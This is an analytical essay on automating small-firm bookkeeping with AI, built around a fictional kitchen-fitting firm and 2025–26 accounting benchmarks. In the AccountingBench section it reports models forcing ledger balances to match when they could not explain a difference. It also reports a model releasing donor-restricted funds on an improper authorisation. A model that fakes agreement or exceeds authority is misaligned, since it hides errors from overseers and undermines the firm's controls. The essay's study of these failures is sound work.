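This is a serious objection to treating accounting judgment as a safe bottleneck, but it depends on the final check catching the mistake. If the software classifies the roof work as a repair when it was an improvement, the report still looks normal, so a ten-minute check probably wouldn't reveal the error. A proper check would mean looking into what was done to the roof, which is the work the chain was supposed to save.

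Chains give firms another reason to automate tasks in bundles, since a small improvement in reliability can make a much longer chain worthwhile. *Workflows and Automation* gives a third reason, based on learning. Workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do because the practice makes them better at their other tasks. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore changes little, and the larger gains come from automating the remaining ones.

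### What has been tested

There is good evidence that neighbouring steps matter. Demirer and colleagues combined exposure ratings from Eloundou and her co-authors with records of what people use Anthropic's AI models for. They took the order of steps partly from business processes that practitioners had documented and partly from a language model's ordering of O*NET tasks. The steps people gave to AI were consecutive far more often than chance would produce. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, people used AI for fewer of those steps when they were scattered. These findings support the researchers' view that the share of exposed steps alone can mislead, but they don't show that task qualities multiply or that anyone's pay rose.

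Evidence on the focus mechanism is thinner. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan goods and collect payment. Cashiers who scanned faster took longer to collect payments, so the two tasks competed for their effort. The experiment supported the idea that workers put more effort into the tasks machines leave them, and get more done. This is close to what Gans and Goldfarb assume, though a cashier's work is very different from deciding how to record a roof in the accounts.

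Office workers who use AI don't always refocus on other tasks. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites Danish research in which chatbot users mostly moved the time they saved into other work, and an experiment with Microsoft's Copilot in which people spent less time on email but didn't change the amount or mix of their tasks. Neither result shows whether the rest of their work got better.

The closest test in accounting comes from Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who studied software that classifies transactions, records accruals and reconciles accounts. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, they analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. Accountants who used the software moved about 8.5 per cent of their time, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, from data entry to work such as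 talking to clients and checking quality. They also supported more clients and finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner.

Gans and Goldfarb's model predicts this shift in how time was spent. The quality measure is less helpful because, although the ledgers became 12 per cent more detailed, detail mostly reflects classification, which the software took over. A very detailed ledger can still have the roof in the wrong account. The firms that adopted the software may also have been better organised to begin with, which would explain part of the faster close.

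More experienced accountants gained more from the software. Stanford GSB reports that experienced staff stepped in when the software's stated confidence dropped, while junior staff tended to accept its answers even when it flagged them as uncertain. This fits Kremer's idea that skill is worth more when the rest of the process goes well. It also means the gains depended on knowing when to overrule the software.

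A direct test would measure how well accountants make their hardest decisions before and after software takes over the coding. Gans lists data that researchers still need, including the time workers spend on each task before and after adoption, and the quality of the tasks left to them.

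## Knowledge that only the organisation has

An accountant can sensibly overrule the software only if she has information it lacks. Some of what she knows is general, such as how tax law treats a roof, but the rest applies to one firm. *Organisation-specific context* means the facts, habits and past decisions that people inside one organisation know but mostly haven't written down.

At Marlow Kitchens, this knowledge starts with the *chart of accounts*, the list of every account in the ledger. Marlow has one account for Materials and another for Workshop Costs. Many firms would put saw blades in the second, but Marlow's bookkeeper has always put them in the first, and she has to keep doing so for the figures to be comparable from year to year. She knows that the builders' merchant's monthly invoice for "goods supplied" is mostly for screws and glue, and that the timber supplier promised the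 owner, over the phone, a refund of 5 per cent of the year's purchases every December. If Marlow buys $60,000 of timber a year, the refund is $3,000, and unless she allows for it, the monthly reports will overstate the cost of timber by an average of $250. She also remembers how she treated last year's odd items, and she asks the head fitter about the vans because the owner would only be guessing.

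Some of this context is in *findable records*, which are written down where anyone would look first. Some is in *scattered records*, which are written down in several places and may contradict each other. Some is *unrecorded knowledge*, which is only in somebody's memory.

### The roof, one question at a time

The builder's $9,000 invoice for "roof works, rear workshop" needs all three. Suppose Marlow's bookkeeper already knows the tax rules and only has to find out the facts.

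| Question | Where the answer is | Type of context |
|---|---|---|
| What did the workshop cost? | Purchase papers: $400,000 | Findable record |
| How did Marlow treat its last building work? | Ledger: new gutters, $2,100, under Repairs | Findable record |
| What did the builder do? | A quote for a new roof at $14,000, a later text message offering a patch for $9,000, and photographs on a fitter's phone | Scattered records |
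| Does the invoice cover anything else? | The owner, who dealt with the builder | Unrecorded knowledge |
| Will Marlow do more work on the building this year? | The owner | Unrecorded knowledge |
| Did the roof already leak when Marlow bought the workshop? | The owner, who remembers a bucket under the skylight | Unrecorded knowledge |
| How long will the patch last? | The builder | Unrecorded knowledge |

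The limit for the small-building option, based on the purchase price, is $8,000, so the invoice seems to be $1,000 over. But if $1,500 of it was for the owner's garage at home, Marlow's share would be $7,500, and the option would apply as long as Marlow spent no more than another $500 on the workshop that year. Before the bookkeeper can rule out the option, she has to ask the owner whether any of the invoice was for the garage and what else Marlow spent on the workshop that year.

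The gutters are a poor precedent. They cost less than the $2,500 threshold for small items, so putting them under Repairs took no judgment. The ledger records where the bookkeeper put them but not why.

The quote and the text message differ on the roof work, but the invoice matches the price in the text, and the photographs show new felt on only part of the roof. So the work was a patch, which is normally a repair. But the bucket suggests that the leak predates the purchase of the building, and if it was a material defect, the patch is an improvement. The purchase survey, the only document on the roof's earlier condition, describes the roof as serviceable and would have led her to treat the patch as a repair. The choice, which depends on the bucket, changes March's profit by nearly $9,000.

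Comparing the quote, the message and the photographs might take the bookkeeper forty minutes, or $16 of her time, while asking about the bucket takes two minutes. Unrecorded knowledge is often the cheapest to get, if the person who has it still works there and somebody knows to ask.

### Why training doesn't supply it

Developers train language models on huge amounts of mostly public text, which doesn't mention Marlow's bucket. Training teaches a model what is usual. If 80 per cent of small firms' invoices for "roof works" are for repairs, a model that has learned this can answer "repair" every time and be right four times out of five. Another million invoices from other firms would make the 80 per cent more precise, but they wouldn't help the model tell whether Marlow's invoice is for a repair.

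A model also does not learn permanently from being told things. Transformer's early-2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that before developers release a model, they freeze its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up saved notes in a separate database. Freezing the weights makes sense because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

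So Marlow has to supply the context itself. Writing a ten-minute note on each of 200 suppliers would take only about 33 hours, or $800 of the bookkeeper's time. But the notes would cover what each supplier sells and leave out the bucket, because when Marlow bought the workshop nobody knew the leak would matter to an accountant years later. A firm can't list in advance all the facts it will need to answer future questions.

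New employees pick up this knowledge by asking questions as they arise, which takes time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, repeats a common remark among employers that a new hire isn't worth the cost for the first six months or more. A clerk on median pay earns about $25,000 in six months, but does plenty of useful work in that time.

The notes also go out of date. If the timber supplier cuts its refund from 5 per cent to 3, the old note is worse than no note, because whoever relies on it won't think to ask. The merchant may start selling heating oil, or the accountant may merge two accounts in January. The bookkeeper learns about these changes without anyone thinking of it as training.

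### The traveller's receipts

Sometimes getting the knowledge from the person who has it takes nearly as much effort as letting that person do the work. An expense claim is one case, because only the traveller can fully explain it. Filing it takes little skill, yet most professionals do it themselves, and no occupation exists to do it for them. Autor and Thompson use this example to explain why jobs mix expert and inexpert tasks.

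Suppose a Marlow fitter comes back from a two-day job with a $140 receipt for a dinner for two. The receipt shows the restaurant, date and amount, but not whether the other diner was the customer, a colleague or his wife, and Marlow would treat each differently. The fitter can fill in the claim himself in five minutes. If a clerk does it, the fitter still spends two minutes explaining the dinner and the clerk spends five on the form. Delegating saves three minutes of the fitter's time but takes five of the clerk's, so it is worthwhile only if the fitter earns more than one and two-thirds times as much as the clerk.

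Software changes this calculation because a program can read the receipt, fill in the form and prompt the fitter to say who the other diner was. The fitter still has to supply that knowledge, which takes a few seconds, but the clerk has no work left.

The same is true of the roof. The owner knew about the bucket, and the bookkeeper knew that an old leak mattered. The bookkeeper's knowledge comes from the tax rules, which a language model has read. Organisation-specific context is a real obstacle to automation, but it protects only the people who hold it. For many of the awkward transactions, those people are owners, fitters and buyers. Bookkeepers hold some of it too, such as where Marlow records its saw blades, but most of that is already visible in the ledger.

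### What happens when AI works on real company files

*FINCH* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on finance and accounting work from real organisations. Most of the material came from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and consisted of about 15,000 spreadsheet files and 500,000 emails from around 150 employees. The rest came from other collections of spreadsheets, investment firms, governments and bodies such as the World Bank.

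The team built its test jobs in three ways. Some came from emails in which one employee asked another to change an attached spreadsheet. Others came from comparing successive versions of a spreadsheet and working out what someone had been trying to do. For the rest, experts started from a finished report and wrote the instructions that would lead to it. An AI model drafted many of the descriptions, and people checked and rewrote them. Most of the 172 jobs combined several tasks, such as finding figures in other files, calculating with them and checking totals, and half involved 15,000 spreadsheet cells or more.

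Human graders passed a job only if the AI had done what the instruction asked without critical errors, omissions or unwanted changes. GPT-5.1 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model at the time of the test in late 2025, passed 38.4 per cent of jobs and took about 17 minutes on each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25 per cent. Only an automated grader marked Claude Opus 4.5, and it passed 43.0 per cent of that model's jobs, against 41.9 per cent for GPT-5.1 Pro.

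GPT-5.1 Pro passed 49 per cent of the jobs with one task, 42 per cent of those with two and 33 per cent of those with three. If each task had an independent 49 per cent chance of success, it would have passed only about 11 per cent of the three-task jobs. The tasks in a job seem to succeed or fail together, as they would if they all depended on whether the model interpreted the spreadsheet correctly, though the jobs also differed in other ways.

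For every failed job, the researchers recorded the first clear mistake. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| First clear mistake | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong formula, or misread logic in existing formulas | 35% |
| Wrong data, such as figures from the wrong sheet or row | 25% |
| Faulty program code | 25% |
| Misunderstood the job, often by missing context in the files | 10% |
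| Bad formatting, charts or reports | 5% |

Only the 10 per cent, about 13 jobs, is explicitly about context, but some of the formula mistakes also involve missing context. *Finch* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes an Enron pricing sheet with a column headed "IF NGPL MidContinent index (@ Baker)". The heading suggests a daily measure of exposure to gas prices, but the formula allows for a 55-day delay in payment. Whoever built the sheet knew about the delay and recorded it only in the formula. The models tended to read the displayed values and neglect the formulas, so they misread columns like this one and carried the mistake into later steps.

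Almost all of this context exists in writing somewhere. Finch can't test unrecorded knowledge, because the researchers rewrote the instructions until each job made sense on its own, and created missing files where necessary. This work, together with writing and checking model answers, took them more than 700 hours, or about four hours a job. Supplying the context alone took less time than that, but the figure gives some idea of how much a newcomer needs to be told before starting. The test also includes little everyday bookkeeping, since only 10 of the 172 jobs involve bills to pay or collect. And because the Enron files are public, the models may have been trained on some of them, which would raise their scores.

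The models tested in Finch are now about a year old, and nobody seems to have published full results for newer ones. The closest substitutes use different tasks. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests agents on building 101 financial spreadsheets and grades them on accuracy and on professional standards of layout and clarity. In Snorkel AI's ranking, OpenAI's Astra, running in Codex, comes first with 16 passes (15.8 per cent), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passes 7.9 per cent. These are experts' exercises that don't depend on knowing one company's habits, so missing context probably explains few of the failures.

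Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* bears more directly on the question. More than 40 accounting professionals wrote 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies at month-end, each with its own ledger, documents and business history. The best model met a little over half of the graders' criteria. The accountants helped to classify the failures, and about seven in ten of those among the top three models were failures of reasoning. Typically, a model found a discrepancy early on but left it out of its final journal entry or contradicted it.

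This weakens the case that a lack of context is the main thing holding AI back, at least when the context is in writing. These models could usually find the facts but then used them badly, so a firm is less likely to solve the problem by giving the AI more documents.

### An agent that reads the firm's files

Defenders of rapid automation have a good reply to much of this section, which is that Marlow doesn't have to write everything down first. AI models now work as *agents*, which can search files, run programs and send messages during a job, so Marlow could give an agent access to its mail, contracts and ledger and let it look.

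The size of an organisation's records is no longer much of an obstacle. A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Transformer reports windows of one to two million tokens, and compares two million to about 25 novels. If a ledger entry takes 50 tokens, a year of Marlow's transactions takes 600,000 and would fit. Several years of email probably wouldn't, but an agent can search it and read only the messages that mention the roof.

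Agents already study files before changing them. The longer *Finch* paper prints a log of Claude Opus 4.6 adding charts to a workbook in ten steps. It read the instructions and examined the file in the first seven, and drew all the charts in the ninth. OpenAI reports that agents from one of its customers, the finance software company Model ML, processed collections of more than 100,000 rows and hundreds of files in one pass. This is a vendor's account, and the case was favourable because the files were in *data rooms*, which sellers organise so that buyers can find things, whereas nobody has organised Marlow's inbox for outsiders.

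With access to the records, an agent could answer three of the seven questions about the roof by reading, including what the builder did, if the owner and the fitter shared their phones. It would have to ask about the other four. It could send the owner one message asking whether the roof leaked when she bought the workshop and explaining why the answer matters, then save her reply in a note so that nobody would have to ask again. The agent would thus put unrecorded knowledge into findable records as a by-product of closing the books. The bookkeeper does some of this too, but much of what she learns is lost when she leaves.

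However, owners may not want software to read their text messages. A note that was right in March may be wrong by June, and an agent has no reason to check a note that is worded confidently. The Enron archive also suggests that even a very large collection of email leaves gaps. Dong and his co-authors most wanted threads that contained both the starting spreadsheet and the corrected one. These were rare among the half a million messages, although the archive covers only part of the company.

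The bookkeeper also learns things she never asked about. She may have heard about the bucket because the owner complained about it at lunch. An agent that sends a list of questions gets answers only to the questions it thinks of, so it does best where the rules make the question obvious, as they do for old leaks. It would do worse with the timber refund, because the invoices contain no sign of one. Even there, last December's bank statement would show a payment from a supplier, which ought to lead a careful agent to ask about it.

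### Is learning on the job the missing ability?

An agent with good notes still reads them as a newcomer would, while an experienced bookkeeper has learned from doing the work. AI researchers call this ability to learn on the job *continual learning*, and they disagree about how much its absence matters. In June 2025, according to Transformer, Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed that it was a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August that it might not be as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought that no separate solution was necessary, because larger systems with more context would become indistinguishable from ones that learn. The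 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that AI would be transformational even without it.

As indirect evidence, Patel (2025) pointed out in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying to train skills into their models one at a time, which would make little sense if a model that learned like a person were close. The companies can reasonably answer that using a spreadsheet is much the same skill in every office, so they can train it once and spread the cost over all their customers. But knowing about Marlow's bucket is worth something only to Marlow, so no developer would pay to train it into a model.

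His later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, explains why neither way of storing such knowledge is satisfactory yet. If the model keeps it in the context window, the memory it needs grows with every token. Patel gives a figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Meta's openly available Llama 3 70B, so Marlow's 600,000-token ledger would take up about 190 gigabytes while the model used it. Newer designs compress this considerably. Storing the knowledge in the weights takes far less memory, but the usual methods need an enormous number of examples. Patel's example of a product that does learn from its users is a feature of the code editor Cursor. It learns only which suggested edits people accept, and it does so from more than 400 million requests a day. At 1,000 transactions a month, Marlow would need over 33,000 years to produce as many examples as Cursor gets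 in a day.

Patel thinks that *on-policy self-distillation* might get round this. Suppose a model has a full week of work on Marlow's books in its context window. The developer then trains a copy without that context to match the original's predictions. The copy learns what was useful for the work without having to memorise every message. He imagines agents learning in roughly this way by the end of 2027.

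Others are trying to reduce forgetting. Google's Nested Learning updates some parts of a model quickly and others slowly, so that the model forgets less of what it knew when it learns new facts. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error training behind many AI agents, calls forgetting "totally curable". He has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. The founders of Engram, another start-up in the field, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that AI's usefulness now depends less on raw intelligence than on understanding new and changing contexts. They may be right, but they have a commercial interest in the claim, and Sequoia is a venture capital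 firm.

For accounting, much depends on whether the missing knowledge consists of facts or skills. Most of the context in Marlow's books consists of facts, such as "the workshop roof leaked before we bought it", and a stranger can use a note of that fact as well as the person who wrote it. Patel doubts that a model can build up skills by leaving itself notes, and compares it to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner write down what went wrong and hand the page to the next beginner. That seems right for the saxophone, but Polanyi's point about knowledge that people can't put into words applies to little of the context in Marlow's books, so notes and searches could supply much of it before anyone solves continual learning.

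A bookkeeper who has coded 10,000 of Marlow's invoices learns to notice when one looks slightly wrong, perhaps because the builder doesn't usually round his prices, even if she can't say what caught her eye. A model with frozen weights could find the same pattern by searching the earlier invoices, but only if something prompted it to look. Mercor's results suggest that practice also helps people stop repeating mistakes. A trainee who left a discrepancy out of the final journal entry would hear about it from the accountant and probably not do it again. A frozen model could make the same mistake every month unless it was given a note about it.

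The tests described here can't show how much such practice helps, because each task starts from scratch. Measuring that would require having an agent keep one firm's books for a year, once with its notes and once without, and comparing its mistakes in the first month and the twelfth.

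## Finding and answering for errors

An agent that kept Marlow's books for a year could learn from practice, but its mistakes could also accumulate. Even a very accurate agent may not save Marlow money if someone has to check all its work to find the few wrong entries.

### How errors add up

Suppose the month-end close has 20 steps, such as matching the card fees or estimating the electricity bill, and an agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If a mistake in one step doesn't make a mistake in another more or less likely, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. The chance of a year of 12 closes without a mistake is 0.98²⁴⁰, or under 1 per cent.

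| Each step right | All 20 steps right in a month | All 240 right in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 82% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 79% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster. If the agent has the wrong account for the builders' merchant, it will get every one of the merchant's invoices wrong. At 98 per cent accuracy it makes an average of 4.8 mistakes a year whether or not the mistakes are independent, but if most of them fall in the same month, more of the other months are clean. The table therefore probably understates the number of clean months.

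There is some evidence that errors bunched together in Mercor's month-end test. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the test, reports that Claude Fable 5 met 56.4 per cent of the graders' criteria and that the median task had ten criteria. If the model's chance of meeting each criterion had been an independent 56.4 per cent, it would have got full marks on a ten-criterion task about once in 300 attempts. With eight attempts at each task, it would have got full marks at least once on about 3 per cent of tasks. It actually did so on 20 per cent.

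Reconciliation can catch earlier mistakes because it compares the books with a record that someone else made. If it catches nine mistakes in ten, the chance of a clean year rises from under 1 per cent to 62 per cent. But it checks amounts, not judgments such as the one about the roof. If Marlow can reconcile 15 of the 20 steps but not the other five, the chance of a clean year is 21 per cent, and about three quarters of the remaining mistakes come from those five steps.

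### A year of one company's books

The closest thing to a year-long trial is AccountingBench, a 2025 experiment described in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, had language models close a year of a real software company's books and compared the results with those of a certified accountant. The best models came close to the accountant's balances in the early months, but the gap grew later in the year, as one would expect if mistakes left in one month's balances carry over into the next. Some models also forced balances to match when they couldn't explain a difference.

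Forcing a balance does more damage than an ordinary mistake. At the end of March, Marlow's bank statement showed $3,170 more than its ledger, because of an undeposited $3,200 cheque and an unrecorded $30 fee. An agent that can't explain the difference could add $3,170 to Cash and record it as Other Income. The two records would then agree, but March's profit would be $3,200 too high. When the supplier deposits the cheque in April, the bank statement shows $3,200 less than the ledger. If the agent forces the balance again, April's profit will be $3,200 too low. The reconciliation would look perfect in both months, so anyone relying on it to break the chain of errors would lose the only sign that something was wrong.

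The models in AccountingBench are long out of date, but newer ones show a related weakness. *FinBalance* (2026) gave six models sets of computer-generated documents and asked for the journal entries and a balance sheet, a list of what a company owns and owes. The best model got 46 per cent of the balance sheets exactly right. When the researchers told models how far off their balance sheets were, the share of exact answers rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three families of models. But the smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at reporting inconsistencies in the documents. It is plausible that they worked on the total instead of the cause of the error.

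Records can also agree because they contain the same mistake. In one of Benchek and colleagues' example tasks, a law firm should record certain costs as an asset because it can recover them from its clients, but it had recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as an expense. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 compared the asset account with the supporting schedule, found zero in both, and concluded that the ledger needed no correction. It had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees. It also did not check why a firm with cases in progress would have no such costs, which an experienced accountant probably would have done.

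### Scores in 2026

Companies that sell accounting software run most of the public tests of AI bookkeeping. One of them, DualEntry, sets 101 questions in eight categories, from classifying bank transactions to month-end close, and marks each answer right or wrong. In DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 79 per cent. Month-end close was much weaker, at about 50 per cent in April. That category has only 12 questions, so one more right answer would add about eight points.

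Scores have risen quickly. DualEntry's earlier edition, *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*, found that none of 19 models exceeded 70 per cent. *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (Abaza, 2026) reports that DualEntry had tested 42 models by August. Grok 4.5 led with 84.2 per cent, one question ahead of Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, both at 83.2 per cent.

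That rise cannot all come from better models. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.6 per cent in the spring edition and 80.2 per cent in August. Presumably DualEntry changed how it ran the test, or something went wrong the first time. In August, Opus 4.6 also beat two newer models from the same company, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

*Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the software company Digits, tests only classification. Digits paid twelve people, a mix of experienced accountants and final-year accounting students, to classify 2,000 real transactions from four businesses, with three people working separately on each. They had the same information as the AI models: the payment's description, its amount and the business's list of accounts. They chose the right account 79.1 per cent of the time, compared with 78.8 per cent for the best general-purpose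 model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on the same transactions.

Later in the year, Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reported that five models did better than the people. The best scored 81 per cent, or 87 per cent when it could also use past transactions, business rules and search. Digits' own product scored 97.8 per cent. Digits' November 2026 ranking gives no scores, but if its order reflects accuracy, the outsourced accountants are still ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and behind only some settings of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. So a model that is stronger overall is not necessarily better at picking accounts from a list.

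The human score of 79 per cent is a low standard. At that rate, Marlow's books would have about 210 misclassified transactions a month, and no owner would put up with that for long. For 10.4 per cent of the transactions, the three people tested each chose a different account. They couldn't look at last year's ledger or ask anyone what a payment was for, so missing context probably explains many of their errors. Marlow's own bookkeeper would presumably do far better.

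Both companies sell products meant to fix the failings they measure. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* quotes DualEntry's co-founder Santiago Nestares, who warns that errors can "quickly cascade through financial reporting" without system-level controls, which are a selling point of accounting systems like his. Digits designed its product to use each business's past bookkeeping, which the models in the basic test didn't have. Any bias from these interests would probably make general-purpose models look worse than they are.

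Benchek and colleagues also measured consistency by running each model eight times on each of 160 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent, but it got everything right in all eight attempts on only 2.6 per cent of tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 solved the largest share of tasks at least once, at 21.5 per cent. On 93 of the tasks, no model got everything right in any attempt. A firm that closes its books every month cares more about consistency than about whether a model succeeds at least once in eight attempts, because the firm couldn't pick out the correct attempt without already knowing the answer.

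These results are worse than they would be in a typical month. The researchers chose companies whose tasks Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had done badly, and they left out any task in which an accountant would need to ask a question. All nine models predate GPT-6. Claude Fable 5 scored 83 per cent on DualEntry's short questions but met 56 per cent of the criteria here, where an average task required it to find and read seven or eight files.

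### What it costs to check

*Checking cost* is the time and money spent finding out whether work is right. Suppose software enters Marlow's 1,000 transactions for a cent each and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. If checking an entry takes a minute, checking them all takes 17 hours. Most such software gives each entry a confidence score. If the least confident 10 per cent of entries contain 80 per cent of the errors, checking only those takes under two hours and leaves two of the ten errors.

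The bookkeeper earns $24 an hour, and coding a payment herself takes her about half a minute. (The people in Digits' test averaged 34 seconds.) Leaving out the time to correct what she finds, her choices are:

| Method | Her time | Total cost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| She codes everything, also with 1 per cent wrong | 8.3 hours | $200 | 10 |
| Software, no check | None | $10 | 10 |
| Software, and she checks the flagged 10 per cent | 1.7 hours | $50 | 2 |
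| Software, and she checks everything | 16.7 hours | $410 | 0 |

Checking everything costs twice as much as doing the work by hand, so software that needs a full check saves nothing, however cheap it is. Checking the flagged entries finds eight errors for $40, or $5 each. Checking the other 900 would find two more for $360, or $180 each, which makes sense only if a missed error costs Marlow more than that. An $80 fuel bill in the wrong account doesn't cost that much, but an error on the roof might. Marlow should also check every large entry, even those the software doesn't flag. If 30 entries a month exceed $2,000, that adds half an hour of checking.

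Delegating pays when the software, the checking and the harm from uncaught errors together cost less than doing the work by hand, including the harm from a person's errors. If the bookkeeper never made a mistake, delegation with flags would save Marlow $150 a month but leave two errors, so it would pay only if each error did less than $75 of harm.

The answer depends on the task, because some work is much easier to check than to do. Finding out why the ledger and the bank statement differ by $3,170 might take an hour, but confirming that a $3,200 cheque and a $30 fee explain the difference takes a minute. Checking the decision about the roof, however, means doing most of the work again.

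Software is not always almost free, either. When Benchek and colleagues allowed up to $50 of computing per task, Claude Fable 5 used $32.36 on average and Muse Spark 1.1 used $5.25, yet they scored within four points of each other. At $40 an hour, $32.36 would pay Marlow's accountant for nearly 50 minutes of work, and she would still have to check the software's result.

### What accountants do with the flags

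The two-hour check works only if the person doing it corrects the errors that the software flags. The best evidence on how accountants behave comes from Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting*, which surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from the 79 firms whose accountants spent less time on data entry after adopting AI. They report that accountants who used AI supported 55 per cent more clients a week than those who didn't. The monthly close took 21.6 days on average, according to the paper's baseline as quoted in *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics. AI users finished 7.5 days sooner, in about 14 days.

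Experienced accountants were more selective about when they used AI. The post quotes a result that each standard deviation of extra experience was associated with 6 per cent more use of AI for classifying transactions and 3 per cent less for accruals. According to the researchers' comments in CFO Dive, junior staff tended to accept even results marked as uncertain, but could also make too little use of suggestions worth taking. MIT Sloan quotes Choi and Xie as finding that accountants in general tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions, even when it suggested diverging categories.

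In the Marlow example, a reviewer who corrects nine in ten of the flagged errors leaves about three wrong entries a month. A reviewer who corrects half of them takes the same two hours but leaves six, so the check removes only 40 per cent of all errors.

The 55 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of AI. Only about a tenth of the accountants surveyed used AI every day, and nearly all those surveyed were customers of the software company that worked with the researchers, so the survey hardly covers accountants who avoid such software. Accountants with many clients also have more reason to adopt AI. Heavy users saved 3.5 hours a week on data entry. If one of them worked 40 hours a week and used all the saved time for new clients, each taking as much time as an existing one, she could add about 10 per cent to her client list. The rest of the 55 per cent would have to come from longer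 hours, faster work on other tasks, or busier accountants choosing AI.

Choi and Xie recognised that the firms had chosen to use AI. Their entry in a public register of trials, *Human + AI in Accounting* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), describes an experiment that avoids this problem by assigning AI to accountants at random. In the pilot, accountants with AI classified transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. This is better evidence than the survey, but it covers only classification, the task software does best, and can't show whether AI lets an accountant take on more clients.

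### Where to put the checks

If software does several steps in a row, a firm also has to decide how often someone stops to look. In the AI chains that Demirer and colleagues model, a person checks only the final result, and the AI starts again if anything was wrong. If t is the time it takes to instruct the AI and check the result once, and q is the AI's chance of getting a step right, the expected time is:

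Time per chain = t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The formula assumes that failures in different steps are independent. In the paper's example, AI gets three successive steps right 95, 30 and 90 per cent of the time, and a check takes 4 minutes. The paper gives no units, so minutes are used here for illustration. Giving all three steps to AI takes an average of 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes, against 35.4 if a person does the first two by hand. AI is faster even though the chain fails about three times in four, because each failure adds only a 4-minute check.

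The accuracy of the accepted results depends on the person noticing the failures. If she misses one bad result in ten, 22 per cent of the results she accepts are wrong, because the chain produces so many bad ones. She also finishes sooner, in about 12 minutes, because she sends less back, so a manager who measured only speed would rate her above someone who caught every failure.

The model also assumes that checking a long chain takes no more time than checking a short one. Demirer and colleagues note that the check could take somewhat longer for each extra step without changing their argument, provided the extra time is less than the step would otherwise cost. For a 20-step close in which the AI gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, the best number of checks depends heavily on that assumption:

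| Checks during the close | If a check takes 10 minutes, however many steps it covers | If it takes 2 minutes plus 5 for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at the end | 15 minutes | 153 minutes |
| 2 | 24 | 127 |
| 4 | 44 | 119 |
| 10 | 104 | 125 |
| 20, after every step | 204 | 143 |

If the final report shows everything the reviewer needs, checking once at the end is by far the best choice. If she has to examine each step, she should check every five steps or so, because a mistake found late means going through everything again. Reconciliations belong in the middle column, because a single comparison with the bank statement tests hundreds of cash entries at once. Judgments such as the one about the roof belong in the right-hand column.

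The order of the steps matters too. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two it does badly. If they alternate, the firm's best option is to do all four by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, it can do both with a single check, and the job takes about 24 minutes. Marlow could set awkward invoices aside as they arrive and decide them all in one sitting, so that the software can process the ordinary ones without interruption.

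### Why someone has to sign

Firms rely on *separation of duties* as well as accuracy. The person who approves a payment is not the person who records it, and ideally neither of them reconciles the bank account. If Marlow's bookkeeper did all three, she could pay herself $2,000, record it under Subcontractors and tick it off against the bank statement, and every check would pass. If the duties were divided, the theft would take two dishonest people. A firm with a dozen employees can't always divide the duties, so Marlow's owner might look through the bank statements herself.

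Marlow could separate recording payments from reconciling them for much less than a second bookkeeper's wages by giving each job to a different AI agent, with neither having access to the other's part of the system. But two agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose the recording agent gets ten entries wrong and the checking agent misses one mistake in ten. If their mistakes are independent, about one wrong entry is left. If half the mistakes come from a misreading that both agents share, five or six are left. The same problem arises when a company and its outside auditor use the same model.

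Agents can also misjudge who is entitled to approve a transaction. In one of Benchek and colleagues' tasks, an organisation held $15,000 that a donor had given for a restricted purpose, and it needed the donor's written authorisation to release the money. Claude Fable 5 presumably got the arithmetic right, but it treated a report by the organisation's own programme director as that authorisation and released the funds.

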